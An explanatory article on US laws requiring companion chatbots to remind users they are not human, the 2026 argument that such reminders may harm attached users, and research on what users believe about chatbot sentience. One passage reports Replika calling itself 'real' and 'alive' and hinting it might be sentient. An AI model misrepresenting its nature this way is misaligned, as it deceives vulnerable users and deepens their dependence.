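# Can reminders that a chatbot is not human harm the people who use it?

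## What did the two researchers argue?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, for a continuing relationship as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, and about half of Replika's users in 2022 had a romantic relationship with the program.

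The words "or a person uses" matter because much of this companionship comes from products that aren't sold as companions. People also bring their grief and loneliness to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion and ChatGPT was the favourite, at 78%. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support use a chatbot marketed for companionship. A 2026 survey quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 for companionship.

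Lawmakers who worry about these relationships have often tried to require the operator (the company that offers the chatbot to the public) to tell users that they are talking to a machine. An opening notice appears at the start of a conversation, and a repeated reminder is the same statement shown again during use, for example every three hours. Most of the companion-chatbot bills that states considered in 2026 call for some disclosure that the user is talking to AI, and New York and Washington also require a reminder every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A Virginia Senate bill that JCOTS reviewed would have required a permanent label on the screen, a pop-up at login, another every 30 minutes, and another whenever the user asked.

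Opening notices and repeated reminders differ mostly in timing. Users see an opening notice before they type anything. Repeated reminders appear at set intervals, whether the user is choosing a film or describing the worst night of their life.

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo published an objection to repeated reminders, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Campos-Castillo, of Michigan State University, studies media and technology and draws heavily on sociology. They criticised New York's law, a similar California law centred on minors, and a health advisory in which the American Psychological Association encouraged developers to build in regular reminders.

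UW-Milwaukee's press release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, dates the paper's publication to 18 February. The Congressional Research Service cites the journal's March issue and gives the paper a slightly milder title, with "can be risky" instead of "are risky".

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper. They argued from existing research on people's relationships with chatbots and ran no new experiment, so they did not test whether reminders distress people. This account of their reasoning is based on their interviews and their universities' releases.

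### The argument, step by step

The case for repeated reminders rests on the idea that people get hurt because they come to treat the chatbot as a person, grow attached to it, and end up depending on it. Attachment here means an emotional bond in which someone seeks closeness to the chatbot and is upset by losing it. Emotional dependence is attachment strong enough that the person keeps using the chatbot despite harm, or cannot cope without it. If the harm begins when users forget what the chatbot is, reminding them should help.

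Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think this gets the psychology wrong. Their argument has five steps:

1. People who are attached to a chatbot already know that it is not human.
2. Knowing this does not prevent attachment.
3. Knowing it may encourage self-disclosure (telling another party private things about oneself), and self-disclosure deepens attachment.
4. A reminder can sadden a person who is isolated and leans on the chatbot for support.
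5. In the worst case, a reminder may prompt a wish to leave this reality and "join" the chatbot.

They do not hold all five with the same confidence, and the difference is easy to lose in a summary.

They present steps 1 and 2 as findings. In *Ask the expert*, an interview on Michigan State's news site, Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026) that several studies show that people who feel connected to chatbots know perfectly well what they are talking to and form strong attachments anyway. One of those studies was the two researchers' own. In WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), a Milwaukee radio interview, Laestadius described their earlier research on Replika, a chatbot that its makers advertise as AI. Its users had formed long-term friendships and romances with it, "fully aware of its status".

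The researchers' first conclusion from these two steps is that reminders may not work. They write, as quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), that there is "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment, and that there is "evidence suggesting that reminders could be ineffective". The first phrase means only that evidence is missing, and the second is qualified by "could". Laestadius also limited the claim to a particular group when she said, in the UW-Milwaukee release, that it would be a mistake to expect much from mandated reminders for users "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". The argument does not cover people whom a chatbot has actually fooled.

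The researchers also argue that reminders might do harm as well as waste people's time, and they describe two separate ways this could happen.

One of the researchers' arguments is that reminders could strengthen a user's attachment to a chatbot. Campos-Castillo says people confide in chatbots because they are not human. A machine will not judge or tease them, or turn their whole school or workplace against them. The researchers introduce this claim with "evidence suggests". They are more confident about the effect of confiding. In the interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo cited "decades of research" showing that sharing intimate details can strengthen an emotional bond. Together, these claims imply that knowing a chatbot is a machine contributes to the attachment. The researchers are more tentative about whether an official reminder would restart or speed up this process, using "may" and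 "could". They also raise a privacy risk, since companion platforms do not owe users the legal confidentiality that therapists do, and users who confide more have more to lose.

Reminders could also hurt users through steps 4 and 5, even if they had no effect on how much people confide (step 3). The two researchers borrow a phrase from recent research, the "bittersweet paradox of emotional connection with AI", to describe users who get real support from a chatbot and are also saddened that it comes from something artificial. They report the paradox as something already observed in research, but only infer that scheduled reminders could bring on the sadness or make it worse, writing that constant reminders "may cause sadness or distress". Laestadius said in the UW-Milwaukee release that for someone who already feels alone, being told that their one source of support is not a human "may backfire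 by making them feel even more alone".

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) helps explain why the researchers singled out isolated people. It applies power-dependence theory, from sociology, to chatbots. On this theory, a person depends more on someone for a resource, in this case companionship, when there are fewer other places to get it. A user with no close friends would therefore find it harder to shrug off a reminder that the chatbot is software than a user with five would. Campos-Castillo told The State News that the risks of reminders would fall unevenly, because the people inclined to turn to chatbots are often making up for a lack of social support or of access to medical care.

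Step 5 is the most speculative and the most alarming of the five. Campos-Castillo said that reminding vulnerable users that their companion is "not reachable in this reality" may risk prompting thoughts and actions aimed at leaving this reality to be with it. She pointed to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot. The two researchers do not say that a reminder prompted that death or any other.

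Users who already know that a chatbot is not human learn nothing new from a reminder. Both routes to harm, confiding more and despairing, therefore depend on a gap between knowing something and having it in mind. A user can know that Replika is software and still not want to be reminded, just as a filmgoer knows the actors are acting but doesn't want to be told so during the film. Laestadius made a similar point on WUWM. She said policymakers may have missed the "more interesting nuance" that you can know something is not human and "still maybe feel like it's still a bit sentient". By her account, erratic behaviour that spoiled the illusion upset Replika's users most, and she is concerned about anything that makes a chatbot step out of its persona.

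The authors' strongest claim is their most modest one, that users who are attached to a chatbot know it is not human. Researchers can check this by asking users, and the authors say that researchers have. The claims that would make repeated reminders dangerous, and not just useless, are hypotheses, and the authors nearly always label them that way.

### What they did not argue

Laestadius told WUWM that she is "fully supportive of guardrails" and that no chatbot should ever lie to its users about what it is, so the argument does not defend chatbots that pass for human. She would also ban marketing that leaves the matter ambiguous, which she said some companies do now. Her position implies that a user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person should get a true answer.

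The authors accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and expect them to do less harm when the conversation is less emotionally charged. But they oppose a fixed requirement to keep repeating the message when nobody knows its effects. They want studies of how to word reminders and when to send or withhold them, which Laestadius called "a critical research priority".

The two researchers do not criticize other kinds of regulation either. Campos-Castillo told Higley about several proposals, including connecting distressed users to crisis services, limiting persuasive design features and teaching people how AI works, and urged caution about only "one proposed solution". She also does not want to get rid of chatbots. She told The State News that they could do some good in health care as a bridge to human support, if regulators follow the evidence.

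Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, started from the same point as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo but reached a different conclusion. She drew on more than a year of her colleagues' interviews with chatbot users, clinicians and developers, who also knew that chatbots are not human. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) concluded that notices of that fact are "not the most effective approach" to preventing isolation or harm. But she recommended regular reminders about the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. She would require these during emotionally heavy exchanges, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are most worried. The fact that users already know a chatbot is not human therefore does not by itself settle whether to tell them less or to tell them something more useful.

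### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage followed the university's release closely, but the headlines tended to make the opinion piece sound like a research study. The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* had "study says" in its headline and opened with the warning of "a new study", which readers would naturally take to mean an experiment with volunteers and a comparison group. Medical Xpress' *Evidence suggests chatbot disclaimers may backfire, strengthening emotional bonds* (2026) called the piece an opinion in its text, but its headline applied the word "evidence" to the backfiring. In the release, "evidence suggests" introduces the claim that people confide in chatbots because they are not human. The researchers infer from this claim that reminders strengthen the bond.

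By the spring, the claim had also broadened. WXPR's *Wisconsin and Michigan researchers*, a public radio item, called the reminders "warning labels", which suggests text on a package rather than a message that interrupts a conversation. It ended by reporting that researchers wanted more study before states adopt "broad AI companion regulations". But the two researchers' stated objection is to one provision of such regulations.

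The Congressional Research Service handled the claim better in its August 2026 briefing, which kept the paper's "may". The briefing says that labels and disclosures may raise awareness of possible harm. It then lists drawbacks, including that users may tire of labels and ignore them, and that constant warnings may "pose mental health risks, particularly for more vulnerable populations", a phrase taken from the paper. By then, however, more than ten states had laws on chatbots, most of them due to take effect from 2027.

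## What do the laws and bills require?

New York's legislature passed a reminder rule in May 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who supported it, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* that humans "tend to anthropomorphize what they interact with", which means attributing human traits to it, such as feelings or intentions. He said people know it's an AI but "start to treat it like it is a human", and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attached.

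Bores's reasoning differs somewhat from the reasoning that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo attack, because Bores already grants that users know what the chatbot is. Bores is concerned that people's behavior drifts during a conversation, and sees the reminder more as a way to interrupt them than to inform them. Evidence that users know the facts doesn't refute this argument, which depends on whether interruptions weaken attachment. The interview offers no evidence that they do, and an opponent would have to show that they leave attachment as strong as it was or strengthen it.

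Other lawmakers worried more about confusion. Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) warns in its opening findings that with minors these systems "may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction", which could lead to emotional dependency. Hawaii's legislators feared that minors might believe a chatbot was human or sentient. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis, describes the products as potentially addictive and recounts the suicide of a 14-year-old who had grown close to a chatbot. It presents the reminder as a way to "counteract some of the issues" but does not explain how it would do so.

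If the problem is confusion, operators should give a notice wherever a user might be confused, and they have little reason to repeat it to someone who isn't. California's rule for adults follows this pattern. New York's rule instead fits the problem of drift, which calls for giving every user the notice more than once.

### New York's section 1702

New York's rule, section 1702 of the General Business Law, has been in force since 5 November 2025. According to the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), it requires only that an operator provide "a clear and conspicuous notification", verbally or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". The operator must give this notification when a user starts an interaction with the companion, though it doesn't have to give this opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction is "continuing", the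 operator must also repeat the notification every three hours or more often.

The rest of the statute, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces, determines who gets the notice. A "user" is anyone in the state who uses an AI companion for personal purposes, whatever their age. An "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

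- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The law covers only systems that do all three. It also exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly claim that last exemption. Since most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose products, the law may not cover many of the conversations that worry lawmakers.

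New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The same penalties apply if an operator has no crisis protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. New York could drop the repeated reminder and still require the crisis protocol.

Section 1702 lets operators choose the wording of the notice, as long as they tell users that the chatbot is not human. An operator could make the notice curt or kind, and could add a helpline number. The rule on timing is much stricter. The three-hour reminder has no exception for a user in distress, so an operator can't withhold it even if it would come at a very bad time. The two researchers want studies of when to withhold reminders, but a New York operator that ran such a study on its own users would risk a penalty.

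### A sentence that is not in the law

In the interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo attributed the words "unable to feel human emotion" to the New York law. They come from Assembly bill A6767, New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), which Assembly member Vanel introduced in March 2025, and do not appear in section 1702 of the law. The two are easy to confuse because A6767 would also have created an article 47 of the General Business Law, with its own section 1702 headed "Notifications".

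A6767 was much stricter. It prescribed the notice's wording and required operators to deliver it aloud or in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. The notice would state that the companion, identified by name if it had one, "is a computer program and not a human being" and that it cannot feel human emotion. The bill did not limit the opening notice to once a day.

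The difference matters because the two messages address different beliefs. Attached users already accept that they are not talking to a human, but Laestadius noted on WUWM that some are less sure whether the chatbot has feelings. Section 1702 does not address that question, whereas someone who believes that a companion cares for them would read A6767's second sentence as a denial that it does. Reading it could easily hurt them, and more so each time it appears.

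The argument that reminders cause sadness is therefore weaker against the law New York enacted than against the one Campos-Castillo quoted. It still has some force, because being told only that the chatbot is "not a human" might hurt, and an operator may still add the harsher sentence. The complaint that reminders are useless is slightly stronger against the enacted law, because the required notice contains only the fact that users are most likely to know already.

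### California and the other states

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), treats adults and minors differently. An operator must tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they were talking to a human. The law doesn't specify when the operator must give this notice or require the operator to repeat it. An app that labels itself as AI on every screen may not have to give adults the notice at all.

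If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are interacting with AI and, at least every three hours of a continuing interaction, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must provide this reminder "by default", which seems to allow someone to switch it off, though the statute doesn't specify who. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

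SB 243 was originally closer to New York's law. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 would have required an opening notice and reminders every three hours for all users, and a later State Assembly analysis still described the same rule. The bill the governor signed in October required repeated reminders only for known minors. California had therefore avoided this kind of mandate for adults months before Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published their criticism of it.

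Twelve states now have companion-chatbot laws. Three were in force in September and nine will take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An earlier survey, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), also counted twelve but named only eleven. It left out Hawaii, whose bill was still awaiting the governor's signature, and dated all the laws to 2026, although New York and California passed theirs in 2025.

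The table's rows for New York, California, Hawaii and Washington are based on the statutes. Oregon's row is based on two side-by-side comparisons, Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The intervals for the other seven states come from MultiState and deserve somewhat less trust. "Some notice" means that Tobey and colleagues report that the state requires telling users about the AI, but don't say when.

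| State and law | Opening notice | Repeated reminder for adults | Repeated reminder for minors | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S3008C | Yes, but no more than once a day | 3 hours | 3 hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Adults only if they might be misled; known minors always; no set time | None | 3 hours, with a break prompt | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | Adults only if they might be misled; minors each session, or a permanent label | None | 1 hour, with a break prompt, or a permanent label | 14 July 2026 |
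| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Some notice | 3 hours (uncertain) | 3 hours (uncertain) | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Some notice | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 540 | Some notice | 3 hours | 3 hours | 2027 |
| Idaho, S 1297 | Some notice | None | 3 hours | 2027 |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | Some notice | 3 hours | 3 hours | 2027 |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Some notice | None | 3 hours | 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Adults only if they might take it for a person; minors always; no set time | None | 3 hours, with a break prompt | 1 January 2027 |
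| Rhode Island, S 2195 | Some notice | 3 hours | 3 hours | 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Yes, every interaction | 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 January 2027 |

Published accounts differ on how often Hawaii requires reminders, probably because the bill changed in the legislature. An earlier draft, Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1*, set a three-hour interval. The act that the governor signed, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), sets an hourly one. The hourly requirement applies only when the operator knows or is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, and the operator can avoid it by keeping a visible disclaimer on the screen. A permanent label gives the same information without interrupting anyone, so it would satisfy a lawmaker who worries about confusion but not one who shares Bores's view.

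Colorado's figure for adults is the least certain in the table. MultiState lists a three-hour reminder for all users. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), mentions a notice to users and further notices to minors but gives no interval for either. In an early text of the bill, three-hour reminders were only one of three options for minors, along with a permanent label and an honest answer when a user asks whether the service is human.

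If MultiState's figures are right, seven of the twelve states will require repeated reminders for adults by the end of 2027, and all twelve will require some version of them for minors. When Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published in February 2026, New York was the only one of the twelve with a reminder rule for adults.

Washington's law also goes further than the others by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, or from producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. This comes close to Laestadius's own demand that no chatbot should lie about what it is. The rule also covers a companion that tells the user to ignore the reminder. It is unclear how far operators can let a chatbot play a human character under this rule.

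Adults in Washington could also end up seeing the hourly reminder meant for minors. To apply the law's separate requirements, an operator has to work out which users are under 18 and use a different reminder schedule for them. Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, suggests that some operators may find it simpler to show everyone the hourly version. Adults would then see three times as many reminders as the law requires for them.

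### New York's second law

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed another New York bill, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't change the reminder rule in section 1702. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) creates a new article 48 and provides that it "shall not supersede, amend, or repeal" article 47, which contains that section.

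The new law restricts the chatbot's behaviour instead of requiring an added message. With a user under 18, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. It also may not flatter the user, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or draw on personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Each violation can cost an operator up to $25,000. These rules cover nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, a much wider group than section 1702 covers.

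An operator must establish that a user is not a minor before offering these features, so an adult who refuses an age check will probably get the restricted chatbot too. Gluck said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

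Section 1702 applies only to systems that ask unprompted questions about emotions and remember earlier sessions. For minors, article 48 bans those questions and severely limits that memory. An operator could therefore argue that the version of its chatbot it offers to minors is no longer an "AI companion" under article 47, and that it owes them no reminder. The attorney general could answer that the definition applies to the product as a whole. If a court accepted the operator's argument, New York's three-hour reminder would in practice apply only to adults, the opposite of California's.

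### The GUARD Act

The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced on 28 October 2025. As introduced, it would have required every AI chatbot to disclose, at the start of each conversation "and at 30-minute intervals", that it is an AI system and not a human being. The requirement covered open-ended chatbots in general, so someone using one to debug code would have received the notice as often as someone in a romantic relationship with a Replika chatbot.

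The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the requirement to repeat the notice every 30 minutes, though some accounts of the bill still include it. The version the committee reported on 11 May 2026, printed in U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires the notice only "at the initiation of each conversation". The same document prints the deleted text, struck through, before its replacement, so a reader who stops at the first version, or a program that discards the formatting, will still find the 30-minute rule.

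Chatbots would still have to give users one repeated notice, at the start of each conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals", saying that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. This notice is about what the chatbot is competent to do, so the two researchers' argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to it, although it would also interrupt the conversation.

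Both versions forbid a chatbot to claim to be human or to answer deceptively when a user asks if it is. Both bar minors from AI companions. The committee raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation and limited the age checks, which had covered all chatbots, to companions. The reported text contains no explanation for dropping the requirement to repeat the reminder every 30 minutes. That text came out three months after the paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, but the timing is not evidence that the paper led to the change.

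The bill is not law. The committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), and it then went onto the Senate's calendar, which allows the full chamber to vote on it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Congress is also considering other chatbot bills. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four child-safety proposals that a Senate committee advanced over the summer, and a rival package that the House has already passed.

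If the GUARD Act passed, it would leave in place any state law "at least as protective" of users. New York and Washington would presumably argue that their three-hour reminders meet that test, so operators could have to show both one federal notice per conversation and the state reminders.

### How many notices would a user see?

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each talk to a companion chatbot for 4 hours and 10 minutes without a break, in their first session of the day. The operator knows the 15-year-old's age and gives only the notices the law requires. The count includes only notices that the chatbot is not human, so it leaves out the GUARD Act's separate notice about professional advice.

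| Law | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S3008C | 2 (start, 3:00) | 2 (start, 3:00) |
| California, SB 243 | 0, or 1 if a reasonable person would be misled | 2 (one at no set time, one at 3:00) |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 2 (start, 3:00) | 5 (start, 1:00, 2:00, 3:00, 4:00) |
| GUARD Act as introduced | 9 (start, then every half hour to 4:00) | 9 on a general-purpose chatbot; none on a companion, which the bill would put off limits |

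Under the reported version of the GUARD Act, the nine notices become one.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warned about "constant" reminders. Nine notices in an afternoon fit that description, and perhaps five do too. New York's single reminder after three hours is hard to call constant, and most conversations will end before it appears. But the people who see it have been talking to a chatbot for three hours without stopping. They probably include some of the most attached users, the people Bores hoped to reach and the researchers fear a reminder would hurt.

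The number of notices also depends on how the time is divided. Suppose the adult instead talks for 40 minutes at six different times of day, for about the same total time, and each sitting counts as a new interaction. New York would require one notice because of its once-a-day limit. Washington would require six, all at the start of a sitting, because no sitting lasts three hours. The GUARD Act as introduced would have required twelve, two per sitting, and the reported version would require six.

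It is unclear whether each sitting counts as a new interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that California's law doesn't make clear what breaks a "continuing" interaction, and New York's law uses the same word without defining it. If a user takes a bathroom break after 2 hours and 50 minutes, the reminder might still appear ten minutes later, or the break might restart the three-hour clock.

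## Do users already know, and does knowing prevent attachment?

The claim that attached users know what they are talking to goes back to *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), a study that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published with three colleagues. The team looked for posts about mental health on r/Replika, a Reddit forum for users of the app, by searching for words such as "lonely", "depressed" and "therapist". They removed irrelevant posts and sorted the remaining 582 into themes. Those posts came from 500 usernames and ran from June 2017 to April 2021.

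The researchers studied how Replika affected people's mental health and did not set out to measure what users believed about it. They found that some users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Oddly, these users also felt that Replika had needs of its own, and they tried to meet them. One felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined the chatbot waiting by its phone. Another wondered whether it was unethical to delete a program that could feel love and loneliness.

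Most of these people seem to have known that Replika was software. The paper describes a "general recognition that Replika was not human", and one user said both that "she's not real" and that the two of them really loved each other. But the paper's evidence is more mixed than Laestadius's later summary on WUWM, which described users as "fully aware" of what Replika was. Several users mentioned forgetting that it was not human. Others asked, apparently sincerely, whether it was sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Replika added to the confusion by describing itself as "real" and "alive" and answering "I might be" when users asked if it was sentient.

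The users who forgot complicate the argument against reminders. They fit Assembly member Bores's description of someone who knows at first that the chatbot isn't human but loses sight of this while chatting. "Several" out of 500 is probably not many, but the researchers didn't count these users, and the study relied on reading posts rather than asking people what they believed.

The sample may also overstate how many users know that they are talking to an app, because anyone who joins a forum about an app knows that it is one. The study is good evidence that a person can know what Replika is and still depend on it, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many chatbot users know what they are talking to.

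### Three beliefs a reminder might address

A user can be wrong about a chatbot in at least three ways. They may think a human is typing the messages. They may accept that it is software but think it is conscious or has feelings. Or they may think the relationship is mutual, and that the chatbot cares about them or needs them as they need it. Laestadius grants that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Such a person rejects the first belief but partly holds the second.

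New York's required notice addresses only the belief that a human is typing. A user can know that a chatbot isn't human and still believe that it has feelings or is fond of them, as a dog owner may believe about a dog. Bill A6767, which New York did not enact, would have added a sentence about emotion.

| What the user believes | "Not a human" (New York's section 1702) | "Cannot feel human emotion" (added by bill A6767) |
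|---|---|---|
| A human is typing | Corrects it | Adds little |
| The chatbot is conscious or has feelings | Doesn't address it | Denies human emotion, but not every kind of feeling |
| The relationship is mutual | Doesn't address it | Denies that the chatbot loves the user back, if love is a human emotion |

The longer notice's claim that the chatbot is not conscious is also less certain than the claim that no human is typing, because it relies on expert opinion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) says that most academic experts agree that current AI systems are not conscious. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that current systems are conscious, and only 3% accepted or leaned towards it. The same philosophers were split on future systems, with 39% accepting or leaning towards the possibility of consciousness and 27% rejecting or leaning against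 it. A statement about consciousness written into law might therefore become outdated.

### What heavy users believe

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They recruited them through Facebook, Reddit, Discord and Prolific, a paid-study website. Among the Replika users, 27.2% believed that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. The question covered any current AI system, so some of them may not have had their own chatbot in mind. Even so, a substantial minority of heavy companion users seem to believe that AI is sentient, and a reminder that a chatbot is not human does not contradict that belief.

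The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group, and coined the term "bounded personhood" to describe how users formed deep attachments to a chatbot while refusing to grant that it had real human qualities. One 52-year-old man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual baby with it, but he was "not ready" to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions. But about half of the Replika users interviewed did credit it with genuine humanlike qualities, and the rest were torn.

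Many interviewees said the conversation felt real while they were having it, but when they stopped to think, they concluded that it couldn't be. A ChatGPT user in his twenties doubted that the program was alive but hesitated to delete the app because doing so would feel like killing it. Surveys measure what people conclude on reflection, but what they feel during a conversation may matter more for attachment and is harder to measure.

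Eight of the Replika users and four of the ChatGPT users believed in a modest kind of mutual relationship, in which their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop. That doesn't require the chatbot to feel anything, and it may well be true, since companies can train models on users' chats. Believing that the chatbot returns the user's affection goes further. Monti et al. (2026), in a critique of Replika that draws on philosophy and law, argue that the app invites emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible".

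*A.I., All Too Human A.I* (Ciriello, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 interviews, 93 survey responses and 166 social media posts about companions such as Replika and Character.AI. Half of the users saw the AI as a friend, 31% as a sexual partner and 19% as a counsellor, despite knowing that they were confiding in something non-human. The researchers describe users who swing between connection and alienation and struggle with a "suppressed awareness" that the companion is artificial. The posts come from people who write publicly about their companions, so they leave out anyone too ashamed to do so or unaware that they are talking to an AI.

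Suppressing a fact means pushing it out of mind, not just forgetting it, and both sides can use this distinction to support their argument. If users suppress the fact that a chatbot is not human, a reminder brings it back to mind, which is what Bores wants. But people tend to suppress thoughts they find unpleasant, which is why Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about forcing this one on them. The study doesn't show which effect a reminder would have.

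### Does knowing make any difference?

Teenagers' accounts look similar. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) quotes from a set of 3,930 Reddit posts in which knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. The researchers started with nearly 900,000 posts from 260 communities, filtered them for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to select those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The model was right about 91% of the time in a check on 1,000 posts. Some of the posters were probably adults, because the researchers could only infer age from the text.

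So knowing that a chatbot is software is not enough to prevent attachment. I think this part of the argument is solid, because clear cases of people who knew and still became attached are all it requires, and there are plenty.

Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may still weaken attachment, even if many attached users know it. Interviews with smokers would show that plenty of people smoke although they know it causes cancer, but would miss the people who don't smoke because they know. The chatbot studies are limited in the same way. Someone who tried Replika, kept in mind that it was software and got bored after a week is unlikely to post about grief on Reddit or to chat for three hours a week, so the studies would probably miss them. To find out whether knowledge weakens attachment, researchers would have to compare people who differ in what they know or have in mind, including people who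 never became attached.

Slight evidence suggests that believing a chatbot has feelings matters more for attachment than believing it is human. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users rated their chatbot as much more sentient than ChatGPT users rated theirs, and also reported much more love for it (6.6 versus 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). But the two products differ in many other ways, and love for a chatbot could lead people to see it as sentient, rather than the reverse. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the bond comes first. Once people have a connection with a robot, she says in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026), "they start to think that it's alive" and that it loves them. If she is right, correcting the belief would not remove the bond that caused it.

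### What surveys can count

Some people outside fan forums also believe that chatbots care about them. In May 2026 Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Such people make up 27% of adult internet users. Of those surveyed, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, 43% agreed that it understands them as a person, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify, and 83% had used ChatGPT while 8% had used Character.AI, so the belief that a chatbot cares may well be more common among people who use companion apps every day.

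Some of those who agreed may not have meant it literally. One respondent wrote that AI doesn't care about them, though it is "good at making me feel like it does". Someone who thinks this could have answered either way. More worryingly, a smaller group (15%) said that their bot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality.

Survey results on whether people think AI is conscious vary so much that the wording of the questions must explain some of the difference. An earlier survey by the Sentience Institute, which BroBible covered, found that a fifth of about 3,500 Americans thought some AI was already sentient. In a University of Waterloo survey, two thirds of respondents thought chatbots were conscious in some form, according to TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*. The phrase "in some form" includes even slight consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness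 to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that such answers can reflect quite different attitudes, not all of which amount to genuine belief. Someone who calls ChatGPT slightly conscious may be convinced of it or may be guessing.

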